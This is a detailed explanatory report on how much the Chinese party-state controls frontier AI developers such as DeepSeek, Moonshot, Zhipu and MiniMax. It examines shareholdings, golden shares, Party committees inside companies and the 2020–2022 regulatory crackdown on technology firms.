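# Chinese state control over the country's frontier AI developers

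## Who builds frontier AI in China, and what would it mean for the state to control them?

Companies in China and the United States train the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the Chinese companies are private, some with state bodies among their shareholders. All of them operate under the Chinese Communist Party, which directs the government, the courts and the army. The Party and the government bodies it directs, together called the "party-state", have wide legal power over any company in the country, but specialists disagree about how much of an AI company's behaviour they actually decide.

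In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, the law scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) consider it too simple to describe private companies as tools of a top-down state, as many accounts do. Using company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, they find that the state usually holds minority stakes, pays companies to pursue its goals and leaves daily management to the founders. They concede that public records do not show every channel of influence. Their listed cases include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, but none of the start-ups that now train several of China's best models, so their finding may not apply to those start-ups.

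### The companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the best capability available in its country. China has at least ten. Five are platforms, meaning large technology companies that fund AI from their other businesses: Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing), ByteDance (the parent of TikTok), Tencent (messaging and games), Baidu (search) and Huawei (telecoms equipment and AI chips). Chinese developers release new models quickly. Alibaba, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu all did so in November 2026, according to *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly round-up by the state news agency Xinhua. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max cost about 60% less per task than the model before it.

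The other five are start-ups, whose histories WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings by a data company, sets out:

- DeepSeek (Hangzhou, 2023) grew out of High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Its R1 model of early 2025 made Chinese AI famous abroad.
- Moonshot AI (Beijing, 2023) makes the Kimi models. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon.
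- Zhipu (Beijing, 2019), which also goes by Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua's computer science department and makes the GLM models. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.
- MiniMax (Shanghai, 2021), under its co-founder Yan Junjie, listed there a day after Zhipu.
- StepFun (Shanghai, 2023) has as its chief executive Jiang Daxin, who came from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

None of the five began as a state-owned company. Treating them as a separate group from the platforms overstates their independence, since Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three.

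It is hard to say exactly which Chinese companies count as frontier developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while the American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model it trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026. Xiaomi, which sells phones and household goods, started its model series only in 2025, and within a year had nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A government that wanted to direct these companies would have many to watch. It could also do without one or two of them, which weakens the bargaining position of each.

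Many of these developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In August 2026 four of the five best open-weight models in the world were Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Once other people have downloaded the parameters, neither the company nor the Chinese government can recall them.

### How far behind the Americans they are

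At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models probably trail the best publicly available American ones by about six months, perhaps by as much as nine. The range is wide because the measured gap depends heavily on which test is used.

The longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have followed an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The gap narrowed in 2026. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put models from Zhipu and DeepSeek four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, prompted claims that China had caught up. In *Have Chinese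 AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) computed a preliminary score for K3 on Epoch's index. The score fell between those of two earlier OpenAI models, which put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Comparing the two countries' fitted trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

Those figures give the time since an American model reached the same score. The projected time for China to reach today's best American model is longer. On scaling01's projection, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after the company announced it in April 2026.

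A lag measured in months can also shrink because American developers speed up, even if Chinese models get no closer in ability. Epoch AI found in the first part of 2026 that the best open-weight models were eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. It also estimated that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. The American frontier had probably sped up, so the same gap in points corresponded to less time.

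Some sources give a far smaller gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, and The Next Web (2026) reported 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November with 1527 points on Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and Kimi K3, the highest Chinese model, was 22nd with 1488. That difference is 2.6%, but ratings of this kind have no natural zero, so the percentage means little and can mislead. By the standard formula for such ratings, users would prefer the Google model in about 56 of 100 comparisons, which makes the two close for ordinary conversation.

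Chinese and American models are further apart on harder and less familiar work. In July Kimi K3 came third on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), at about half the cost per task of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index, giving 60% of the weight to tests that were private or had hidden answers, and more weight to long practical tasks. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from three points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Training on public test questions may explain part of the earlier closeness, but nobody can say how much because the tester changed two things at once. The gap is wider still in cyberattack ability. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack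 ability, study shows*, reported a British and American study in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%.

The summer estimates also predate several American releases in the autumn. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives the pessimistic end of the range, nine months. He points to American export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

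### The state bodies above them

The gap has affected policy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which Chinese leaders loosen control over companies to promote growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. The agency leading AI policy has changed with these shifts.

The Party's top leaders, meaning Xi Jinping, the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee, decide what AI is for and how much it matters compared with other goals. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns those priorities into plans and targets. It issued the 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and it runs the current "AI+" programme, which aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, transport and public administration.

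The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work under the 2017 plan. It set up advisory committees, directed research funding and named certain companies, most of them private, as "national champions" in AI. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China became more influential than the ministry. It began as an internet content regulator and is also the office of a Party commission, so companies that deal with it are dealing with both the Party and the government. It writes and enforces the rules on what AI services may show the public, and it keeps the register in which companies must file their algorithms.

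After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the economy slowed, the leadership gave a larger role to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that decides which industries and large projects get official priority. The NDRC's recent statements on AI are mostly about its use. Xinhua reported that at a press conference on 3 November 2026, the agency promised to concentrate first on mining, work at heights and disaster rescue, and to keep building state test centres for AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine.

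Other bodies hold narrower powers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms, software and electronics and sets technical standards. In November, it and five other departments picked 34 model factories, which together had developed more than a thousand industrial AI agents. The Ministry of Commerce decides which technologies need an export licence. The state-asset regulator, SASAC, exercises the state's ownership rights over the large central enterprises, including the telecoms operators, whose data centres AI companies can rent. It has no such rights over private developers.

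City and provincial governments have the most day-to-day contact with the companies. They hand out subsidies, tax breaks and grants, build technology parks, and invest through their own funds. They also compete to attract developers. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen each have AI policies. Cheng and Lim find that local officials carry out national goals mainly with money and seldom with penalties.

The state is also made up of many agencies, which do not always agree. Seven national bodies issued the 2023 rules on generative AI, including the Cyberspace Administration, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The first draft, in April, would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no company could do. Singer and Sheehan report that scholars objected in print and Baidu lobbied quietly, and the July version was milder.

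### What counts as control

Whether a company is "private" or "state-owned" does not settle who runs it. Vehicles belonging to MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, held 22.7% of its shares after a share sale in July 2026, but he controls the company because his shares carry extra votes. When MiniMax listed in January of that year, they gave him 72.1% of the votes. A large shareholder can also have little control over a company, and a government can stop a company from acting without owning any of it.

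It is more useful to define control by who makes particular decisions. Six decisions cover most of what a state might care about in an AI developer's work: who owns the company and votes its shares, whether its models are released to the public, how much compute (chips and data centres) it gets, whether its people and technology may leave the country, whether armed forces use its models, and what its researchers try to build.

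The state can have three degrees of control over any of these. *Inducement* means rewarding a choice, as cities do when they subsidise developers that move there. *Veto* means being able to forbid a choice, as regulators did in 2020 when they halted the share listing of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, at the last minute. *Command* means being able to order a particular action. Rules from 2022 required platforms to let users switch off algorithmic recommendations, and the platforms complied. The same rules required them to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan judge too vague to enforce. An order is weak evidence of command if officials cannot tell whether anyone has obeyed it.

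The table gives an invented example of each combination. Establishing whether the Chinese state has a given power, and whether it has used it, requires evidence.

| Decision | Inducement | Veto | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and votes | Investing on generous terms | Blocking a sale or listing | Appointing the chief executive |
| Release of models | Quicker review for favoured companies | Refusing permission to launch | Ordering a company to publish or withdraw a model |
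| Access to compute | Paying part of the rental bill | Forbidding the purchase of certain chips | Assigning chips to a named project |
| Departure of people and technology | Honours and money for those who stay | Refusing a researcher's travel or an export licence | Ordering a company to bring work back from abroad |
| Military use | Offering contracts | Forbidding sales to a foreign army | Requiring a company to adapt a model for the army |
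| Research goals | Grants for chosen topics | Forbidding a line of research | Setting what the next model must be able to do |

A state may fall in different columns of the table for different rows. If it relies on the first two columns, directing private companies through rewards and refusals without owning or running them, this is *state steering*. It gives the state much less control than a state laboratory run by a minister would, but it may be enough for what the leadership wants.

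The evidence of state control needs careful interpretation because companies and governments often want the same thing. A developer that builds tools for factories while the planning agency is promoting AI in factories may be obeying, seeking a subsidy or following its customers. The informative cases are those in which the company wanted something else. The record of these cases is incomplete, because a company that expects the state to refuse a request may never make it.

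### Gradual takeoff

Who makes these decisions would matter more if AI became much more powerful than it is now. A *gradual takeoff* is a rise of AI from today's level to far beyond human ability that takes years and has visible intermediate stages. In a sudden takeoff, over days or weeks, most of the outcome would depend on whoever happened to be running the leading system, and outsiders would have little time to step in. A gradual takeoff gives companies time to turn each new model into money, customers and political influence, and gives governments time to see what is coming and tighten their control or take over the work. At every stage, somebody must choose whether to release the next model, who gets the chips to train the one after it, and whether the army may have it. The technology's growing power would go largely to whoever makes those choices, whether companies or the state. Who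 holds each decision at the start, and how easily it can change hands, would therefore affect who holds power in the country at the end.

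## Does the state own the companies or hold votes in them?

Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors appoint its managers, so buying shares is the most direct way for a state to take control of a company. The Chinese state has put a good deal of money into the leading AI start-ups but holds few votes in those with clear ownership records. At DeepSeek, which has the best records, state investors had paid for about 5% of the company by November 2026. They probably held about 0.4% of the votes, and the founder about 92%.

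### Where the shares are

Most of the five start-ups began with two corporate layers. The top layer is a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong company beneath it. Venture funds and founders own shares in the holding company, which lists if the group goes public. The bottom layer is an operating company in China, which employs the engineers, earns the revenue and holds the licences. China limits foreign investment in internet services, so contracts often connect the two layers instead of shares.

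Anyone can look up the Chinese operating company's shareholders in China's corporate registry, but the holding company files nothing there and its own register is usually private. State bodies buy into the operating company, so the public register is the right place to look for them, but it doesn't always show who financed the group. StepFun's last register before April 2026, for example, listed the founder as owning 99%, although Tencent had also invested. StepFun then dismantled this two-layer structure and became a joint-stock company, and by August the data company WireScreen was still waiting for the new register. Shanghai state vehicles, Pudong Venture Capital and the state insurer China Life had joined StepFun's funding round in January, so the state owns some of the company, but the size of its stake is unknown.

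### Tracing a stake to its final owner

Many of the shareholders on a Chinese company's register are funds or partnerships with investors of their own. A *look-through stake* is a holding found by tracing these shareholders back to their final owners. The calculation multiplies the percentages along each chain of ownership and adds the results. Suppose a city government owns 40% of an investment company that supplied half the money in a fund, and the fund owns 10% of an AI developer. The city's look-through stake is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. If the city also supplied a quarter of the money in another fund that owns 4% of the developer, its stake rises by 1 percentage point to 3%.

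Moonshot's Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders: its founder, Yang Zhilin, with 51.8%, a Tencent vehicle, and funds, partnerships and individuals. None is a government body. In August 2026, WireScreen traced these shareholders to more than 30 final owners, including 18 government bodies that together hold 18.1% of the company. The national pension fund has 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7%, the central state-asset regulator 1.3%, the city of Yangzhou about 1% and Shanghai's state-asset regulator 0.8%. Thirteen provincial, city and district offices hold the rest of the 18.1%. WireScreen counts state enterprises (4.5%), government guidance funds (3.6%) and state-linked insurers (1.8%) separately. If none of these holdings overlap, the state-linked total is 28%.

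The 18.1% stake in Moonshot is split among 18 separate owners, so it carries less influence than a single shareholder with 18.1% of the votes would have. The owners include a pension fund and a city in Jiangsu province, which have no obvious common plan for an AI company. They all hold their stakes through funds or partnerships, whose managers normally vote the shares. A look-through stake measures an owner's claim on the money, which can overstate or understate its control. For example, a state body that owns 51% of a firm that owns 51% of a developer has a look-through stake of only 26%, yet it can outvote everyone else at both levels.

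WireScreen sells this kind of data, and no published document confirms its figure for Moonshot. Its figure for DeepSeek can be checked against another estimate. In August, WireScreen put the founder's stake at 81.6%. DeepSeek then issued new shares that raised its registered capital by 21.1%, which should have cut that stake to 67.4%. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimated it at 67.42%.

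WireScreen's claim that two of Tencent's founders have a personal exposure of 2.7% to DeepSeek is more doubtful. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), Tencent itself had just over a third of a partnership that owned 8.52% of DeepSeek, which gave it about 2.8% of the company. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the founders may be only the nominal owners of a Tencent subsidiary.

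### Zhipu and MiniMax

Listed companies have to publish firmer figures. According to Zhipu's prospectus, government bodies hold 4.9%, Tsinghua University, a public institution, holds 3.5%, and eight shareholders who have agreed to vote together hold 30.2%. Zhipu has no majority owner, so the state's combined 8.4% could decide a close vote, but it could not block a major change alone. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger or a change to the company's constitution, so blocking one takes more than a third.

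State shareholders can also help a company find customers. The Edge Singapore reported that Zhipu's backing from Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds helped it win contracts from state-owned customers. That gives Zhipu a reason to keep officials happy regardless of their voting power.

The state would gain little influence by buying shares in MiniMax, because the founder's extra votes give him control. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6% of the shares. WireScreen gives no figure for government holdings.

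### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Until 2026, DeepSeek relied on money from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. When it first sought outside investors, the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, was rumoured to be leading the round. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang himself was the largest investor, with about 20 billion of the round's roughly 50 billion yuan.

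Outside investors in DeepSeek had to pay into a limited partnership managed by Liang, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relayed a report by The Information. They got no votes and could not sell for five years. The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with votes and no lock-up. This central government fund was set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, nearly all from the Big Fund's third phase.

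Reuters could not verify these terms, but the registry entries that appeared in July are consistent with them. The national AI fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek directly, and the investors' partnership held 8.52%. At that point, the state's small direct stake carried the only outside votes in the company.

State investors supplied about 27% of the money in DeepSeek's October round, up from 2% in the June round, which was half the size. The Information obtained the details for *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which the Chinese technology site 智东西 summarised. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through, partly because Nvidia chips were getting more expensive. Over the four months of fundraising, the price of a server with eight B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan.

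| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Reported value of DeepSeek afterwards | 330 to 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), the battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL's funds (10 billion each), China Mobile and CITIC Securities (about 8 billion each) |
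| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Stake bought through the investors' partnership | 8.52% | 17.27% |
| National AI fund | About 1 billion yuan | About 1 billion yuan |

Readers can check the 27% against the registry. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists all 31 outside partners in the October partnership and their shares of it. China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities and vehicles linked to China Life and the investment bank CICC together hold 24.9% of the partnership. Adding a fund linked to the state-owned chipmaker SMIC and the national AI fund's separate billion brings the state's share of the whole round to 27%.

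That is 27% of the new money. The October partnership owns 17.27% of DeepSeek, so the state investors in it indirectly hold about 4.6% of the company. WireScreen's August figure of 0.28% for the state's stake predates these investments.

The national AI fund is not among the partnership's 31 partners, so its October money must have gone in some other way. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the partnership subscribed 3.439 million yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. The total had risen by 3.471 million yuan, or 32,000 more. At the price Tencent paid, that extra capital would have cost just under 1 billion yuan, about what the fund invested. The fund probably bought directly again, with voting rights, and now holds about 0.39% of DeepSeek.

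### Whether the new state investors vote

郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the state investors in the October partnership have no votes in DeepSeek. The legal structure supports this, because in a Chinese limited partnership the general partner runs the business and the limited partners supply money and stay out of management. 刘 (2026) found in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* that the June and October partnerships have the same general partner, a company in which Liang holds 99%. So although China Mobile's 8 billion yuan bought it a claim on about 1.3% of DeepSeek, Liang votes those shares.

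If votes follow registered capital, Liang controls about 92% of them. He has 67.4% himself, 17.3% through the October partnership and about 7% through the June partnership, whose stake the new shares diluted. DeepSeek has not commented on the terms, and the partnership agreements are private, so a large investor could have a right of consent that does not appear in the registry.

The treatment of investors who wanted better terms is more informative than the percentages. According to 杨, one state investor stayed out of the October round because its rules forbade it to enter such a structure. Other investors asked for concessions through fund managers and were usually told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also vetted investors and turned at least one away. All this comes from unnamed people close to the deal. If they are right, a private company set terms that a state investor could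 not accept, and went ahead without it. The accounts do not suggest that senior officials tried to get votes for the state investors, so they do not show what would have happened if Beijing had insisted.

The state investors may have influence that does not depend on votes. China Mobile and China Telecom run data centres and sell computing to businesses, and DeepSeek looked for investors in industries it could work with. A company that rents servers from a shareholder, or reaches customers through one, has reason to consider that shareholder's wishes.

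### Golden shares

A *golden share* is a small state holding, often about 1%, that can give the state much more power than its size suggests because it comes with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. China's version began in state media. In 2013 the Party leadership approved trials of "special management shares" at important state media organisations that were becoming companies, so that they could take private money while the state kept final control over content.

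Regulators later extended the idea to private internet platforms. In 2020 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese operating company of Weibo, a social media service. The investor got the right to appoint one of three directors and to veto some decisions on content and future financing. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund connected to the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance has said that the stake is required for its media licences in China and has no bearing on its business abroad. In 2023 an entity linked to the same fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou.

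ByteDance and Alibaba are therefore the frontier AI developers with well-documented golden shares. Each stake is in a subsidiary that handles media. The publicly known rights concern content and company business, and none is specifically about how the group trains its models. A director of the subsidiary may still learn a lot about the group's plans.

The five start-ups have no known golden shares. A government body that held one in Moonshot would normally appear on the company's register of direct shareholders, and none does. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek resembles a golden share in being tiny, direct and the only outside holding with votes, but the published accounts mention only ordinary votes and an exemption from the lock-up. Without a board seat or a veto, the fund cannot block decisions with 0.39% of the votes.

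### Is a small stake enough?

Cheng and Lim interpret the state's minority holdings as a sign that it leaves managers free. The state owned an average of 6.17% of the 15 "national champions" they studied, and they found that it influenced large strategic decisions through board seats and preferred shares. The average is hard to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree on how many of the 15 have any state equity. It would be about the same if the state owned 6% of every company or 30% of three and none of the other twelve, but the state's position would be very different.

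The opposing view is that the size of the stake hardly matters when the shareholder is a one-party state. The other two directors of ByteDance's subsidiary are unlikely to overrule a colleague whose backers include the internet regulator, because the regulator can harm the company in many other ways. On this view, one board seat gives the state enough influence, and buying a larger stake would waste money.

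The state's power over ByteDance comes mainly from regulation. If the state sold its 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary, the Cyberspace Administration could still fine the company or suspend its apps. The stake adds early information and a way to object privately before a decision becomes public. The national AI fund has some of these advantages at DeepSeek. Chinese law lets a direct shareholder in a company of DeepSeek's type read shareholder and board resolutions and ask to inspect the accounts. The investors in Liang's partnerships have no such direct right, and 杨 reported that they received little information about the company.

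Evidence from the start-ups supports Cheng and Lim on the narrower question of who wins a shareholder vote, even though none of these companies was among the paper's listed cases. The state cannot outvote Liang at DeepSeek or Yan Junjie at MiniMax, and its holdings in Moonshot are scattered across funds usually managed by others. Most of its investment in these companies serves as an inducement, giving them more money and a reason to stay on good terms with officials. StepFun could prove to be an exception once its new register is public.

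Share registers cannot show how free management is in general, because regulators can restrict a company without a shareholders' vote, as they did when they stopped Ant Group's listing. DeepSeek may soon need approval from the Shanghai exchange and the securities regulator for a listing of its own. 郑 reported that it has hired CITIC Securities, one of its new state investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR market, and 刘 cited market reports that it would apply by the end of 2026. The prospectus should reveal any special rights that the national AI fund has. A listing would also end the five-year lock-up on the June investors, and if the partnerships then hand out their shares, China Mobile and the other state investors would get votes of their own.

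## What do Party committees and political pressure do inside private AI companies?

The Communist Party can have an organisation inside a company without owning a stake in it. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all have one. In private companies, these organisations seem to deal mostly with staff, political training and, at internet companies, content checks. There is little evidence that they make business decisions. Pressure from outside has had much larger effects. Between 2020 and 2022, regulators stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale and fined two technology companies about 26 billion yuan in total, so founders now have good reason to anticipate what the leadership wants.

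### The legal basis

A *Party committee* is an organisation of Communist Party members inside a company. People often call the smallest ones Party cells. The Party's constitution requires an organisation in any workplace with three or more full members, and those members must join it and attend its activities. According to the constitution's English text (China Daily, 2023), lower Party organisations must carry out the decisions of higher ones even when they disagree, and a higher organisation can replace the leaders of a lower one. An engineer or executive who belongs to the Party therefore has duties to people outside the company.

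Article 18 of the National People's Congress' *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides for Party organisations in companies of every kind and requires companies to give them the "necessary conditions" for their activities. Under a 2014 Party and government notice, companies also pay the organisations' running costs. Article 18 does not give the organisations a board seat, a vote or a right to approve decisions.

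Article 170 gives the Party organisation a "leading role" and has it discuss major business matters, but only in companies that the state wholly owns or controls. Boards of those companies refer major questions to the Party committee before deciding them, and one person usually serves as both chairman and Party secretary. *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*, a study drawing on official documents and interviews, found that the Party dominates decisions and appointments in state-owned enterprises. The known state stakes in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are far too small for Article 170 to apply.

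The Party constitution gives the committee a softer role in private companies, which is to guide and supervise the company in obeying the law, lead the trade union, protect the interests of everyone involved and promote the company's "healthy development". In a 2012 directive, the Party went further and asked private firms to seek guidance from local Party leaders on important management decisions.

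Many private companies have since written the Party into their articles of association. About 5% of those listed on mainland exchanges had done so in 2018, and almost half had by 2022. The standard clause repeats the wording of the Company Law, so it gives the Party little additional power. DeepSeek may soon have to adopt such a clause if it goes ahead with a listing in Shanghai.

### Where the 73% figure comes from

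The often-quoted figure that 73% of China's private companies have a Party organisation comes from the Party's statistics for 2017, published on 30 June 2018, according to *Operationalization and Measurement of Party-State Permeation*, a research appendix on China's 500 largest companies. The figure is now almost nine years old, but MacroPolo's *Party Committees in China's Private Sector*, an unsigned web page, gives it as the 2024 share without citing a source.

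The Party also calculated the percentage of private firms with Party organizations from a small part of the private sector. Gan and Tang (2017), in *China's Communist Party makes big inroads into foreign-funded firms*, reported that 67.9% of 2.73 million private enterprises, or about 1.85 million, had them in 2016. But China had 14.369 million private firms in 2017, according to Xinhua's *China's private firms rising to prominence in past 70 years* (2019), and 1.85 million is about 13% of that total.

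In *Has the Communist Party of China (CPC) increased its control over private corporations?*, the law scholar Hawes (2022) put the share even lower, at around 7%. He found that the number of private firms with Party branches fell by about 400,000, or 21%, between 2017 and 2019.

An official survey gives a figure between these extremes. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* reported that 48.3% of 3,973 private firms surveyed in 2018 had a Party organisation, up from 35.6% in 2012. Mainstream Weekly suggests that the Party's higher number may include joint branches, each covering several small firms.

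An AI developer's size is a better guide than any of these averages to whether it has a Party organisation. Among the surveyed firms without one, 84% said the reason was that they employed too few Party members. Of the 500 largest private companies, 92.4% had a Party organisation.

### What the committees do

*The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* (Johnson, 2023), a report for the Hoover Institution, examined Alibaba, Ant and ByteDance. Johnson found that Alibaba and Ant have complex internal Party organisations, while ByteDance's structure remains opaque. Companies rarely disclose these organisations to investors. He argues that companies with them tend to act in the Party-state's interests. But a platform with no committee would still have to please its regulators, so the pattern does not establish that the committees cause the behaviour. Johnson warns that nobody can independently verify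 the online sources he used.

An episode at ByteDance suggests that a regulator's actions can strengthen a company's Party committee. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi. The founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology the next day, promising to strengthen Party work inside the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The committee had not prevented the offence, but giving it a larger role was part of how Zhang repaired relations with the government.

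There is no good public evidence of what the committees at Tencent and Baidu decide. More information is available about NetEase, a large games and internet company, because its managers gave interviews in September 2023. NetEase had 1,331 Party members among 30,000 staff. Its Party secretary was one of twelve vice-presidents, and neither the chief executive nor any board member sat on the Party committee. The public affairs director said the committee had no influence on commercial decisions. During two Party congresses, however, a team guided by the committee checked the company's news and advertising and made more than 200 suggestions.

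The other three companies differed widely. At CVTE, an electronics manufacturer, 1,700 of 6,000 employees were Party members, and the heads of personnel and risk control held matching posts on the company's Party committee. The chief executive of a small biotechnology company called its committee mainly symbolic. The chief executive of a family-owned tourism group said its board made all commercial decisions. Four companies in one commercially minded province are a small sample, and executives talking to foreign researchers had reason to play down the Party's role.

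Hawes, drawing on larger surveys, also concludes that owners have largely taken control of their companies' Party branches, whose officers they appoint and pay. In a 2010 national survey, almost 70% of private entrepreneurs who belonged to the Party were also the Party secretary of their own company. Branches typically met once every three to six months, and 15% of firms held no regular Party meetings. Only 0.4% of entrepreneurs in one survey thought the branch was essential to their business. Most of these data predate the Party's stronger push into private companies after 2017.

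Researchers disagree about what it means when a founder is also the Party secretary. The appendix that traced the 73% figure includes a Party Influence Index, which scores a company on whether it has a Party cell, whether its top executives are Party members, whether those executives also lead the cell, and whether its articles of association mention the Party. A founder who ran both the company and the cell would push the score towards the maximum, which the index labels a high degree of Party control. Hawes sees the same arrangement as a sign that the owner controls the cell. A disagreement between the founder and the Party would show which reading is right, but such disagreements rarely become public.

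Statistical studies have linked Party cells in private firms to more charitable giving and better social insurance for employees. It is hard to tell whether the cells caused this. Sixth Tone reported that large firms, and firms whose owners already have political ties, are the most willing to set up cells, and such firms might have given more to charity anyway.

The clearest sign that Party committees intervene in management comes from foreign companies. CNAS's *Against Atrophy* (2019) describes Party representatives who demanded a say in layoffs and promotions. A similar demand at an AI developer could affect who works on its most sensitive projects.

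Almost nothing is public about Party organisations inside the five AI start-ups. All five probably have enough Party members to be required to have one. Even at NetEase's low rate of about 4%, a start-up with 200 employees would have around nine Party members, three times the minimum. It is not known whether any such cell discusses model training or merely meets a few times a year.

### Founders in political bodies

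The Party also tries to influence company owners directly. It calls its efforts to win over influential people outside its ranks "united front" work. A Party opinion translated in CSIS's *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector* describes this work as an important means of leading the private economy. The Party rewards some entrepreneurs with seats in the national legislature or in the advisory body that meets alongside it every March. Until 2023, Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, sat in the legislature, and Baidu's founder, Robin Li, sat in the advisory body.

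These seats carry prestige and access to officials, but little power over policy. No private entrepreneur sits on the Party's Central Committee, the body of senior officials from which the top leadership comes. At the March 2026 meetings, Xiaomi's Lei Jun and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, submitted proposals on existing leadership priorities, including computing power and standards for humanoid robots. *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (Nye and Sun, 2026) describes this as *biaotai*, a public declaration of loyalty to the official position. The proposals may also have been lobbying, since Xiaomi develops robots and would benefit from favourable standards.

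### The crackdown of 2020–2022

Ant ran Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps, and a large consumer lending business. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators in October 2020, shortly before Ant was due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The authorities suspended the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was to begin. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform.

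Johnson's chronology makes it unlikely that the speech caused all this, though many accounts treat it as the cause. The antitrust investigation of Alibaba reportedly began in July 2020, and new rules for financial holding companies came out in September. Regulators already had ordinary reasons to intervene, because Ant was arranging loans on a huge scale and Alibaba's exclusive contracts would have drawn attention in many countries. The speech may explain why officials acted so suddenly in November.

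The pressure eventually led Ma to give up control of Ant. In January 2023 the company announced changes that cut his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%. The state did not have to buy his shares. Liang Wenfeng's 92% of the votes at DeepSeek protects him from other shareholders but would not protect him from this kind of pressure.

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 despite regulators' concerns about its data. Within days the Cyberspace Administration opened a review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022, after Didi had left the New York exchange, the regulator fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. The regulator also accused Didi of "feigning compliance while acting in opposition" (Nye and Sun's translation), so officials were punishing disobedience as well as the misuse of data.

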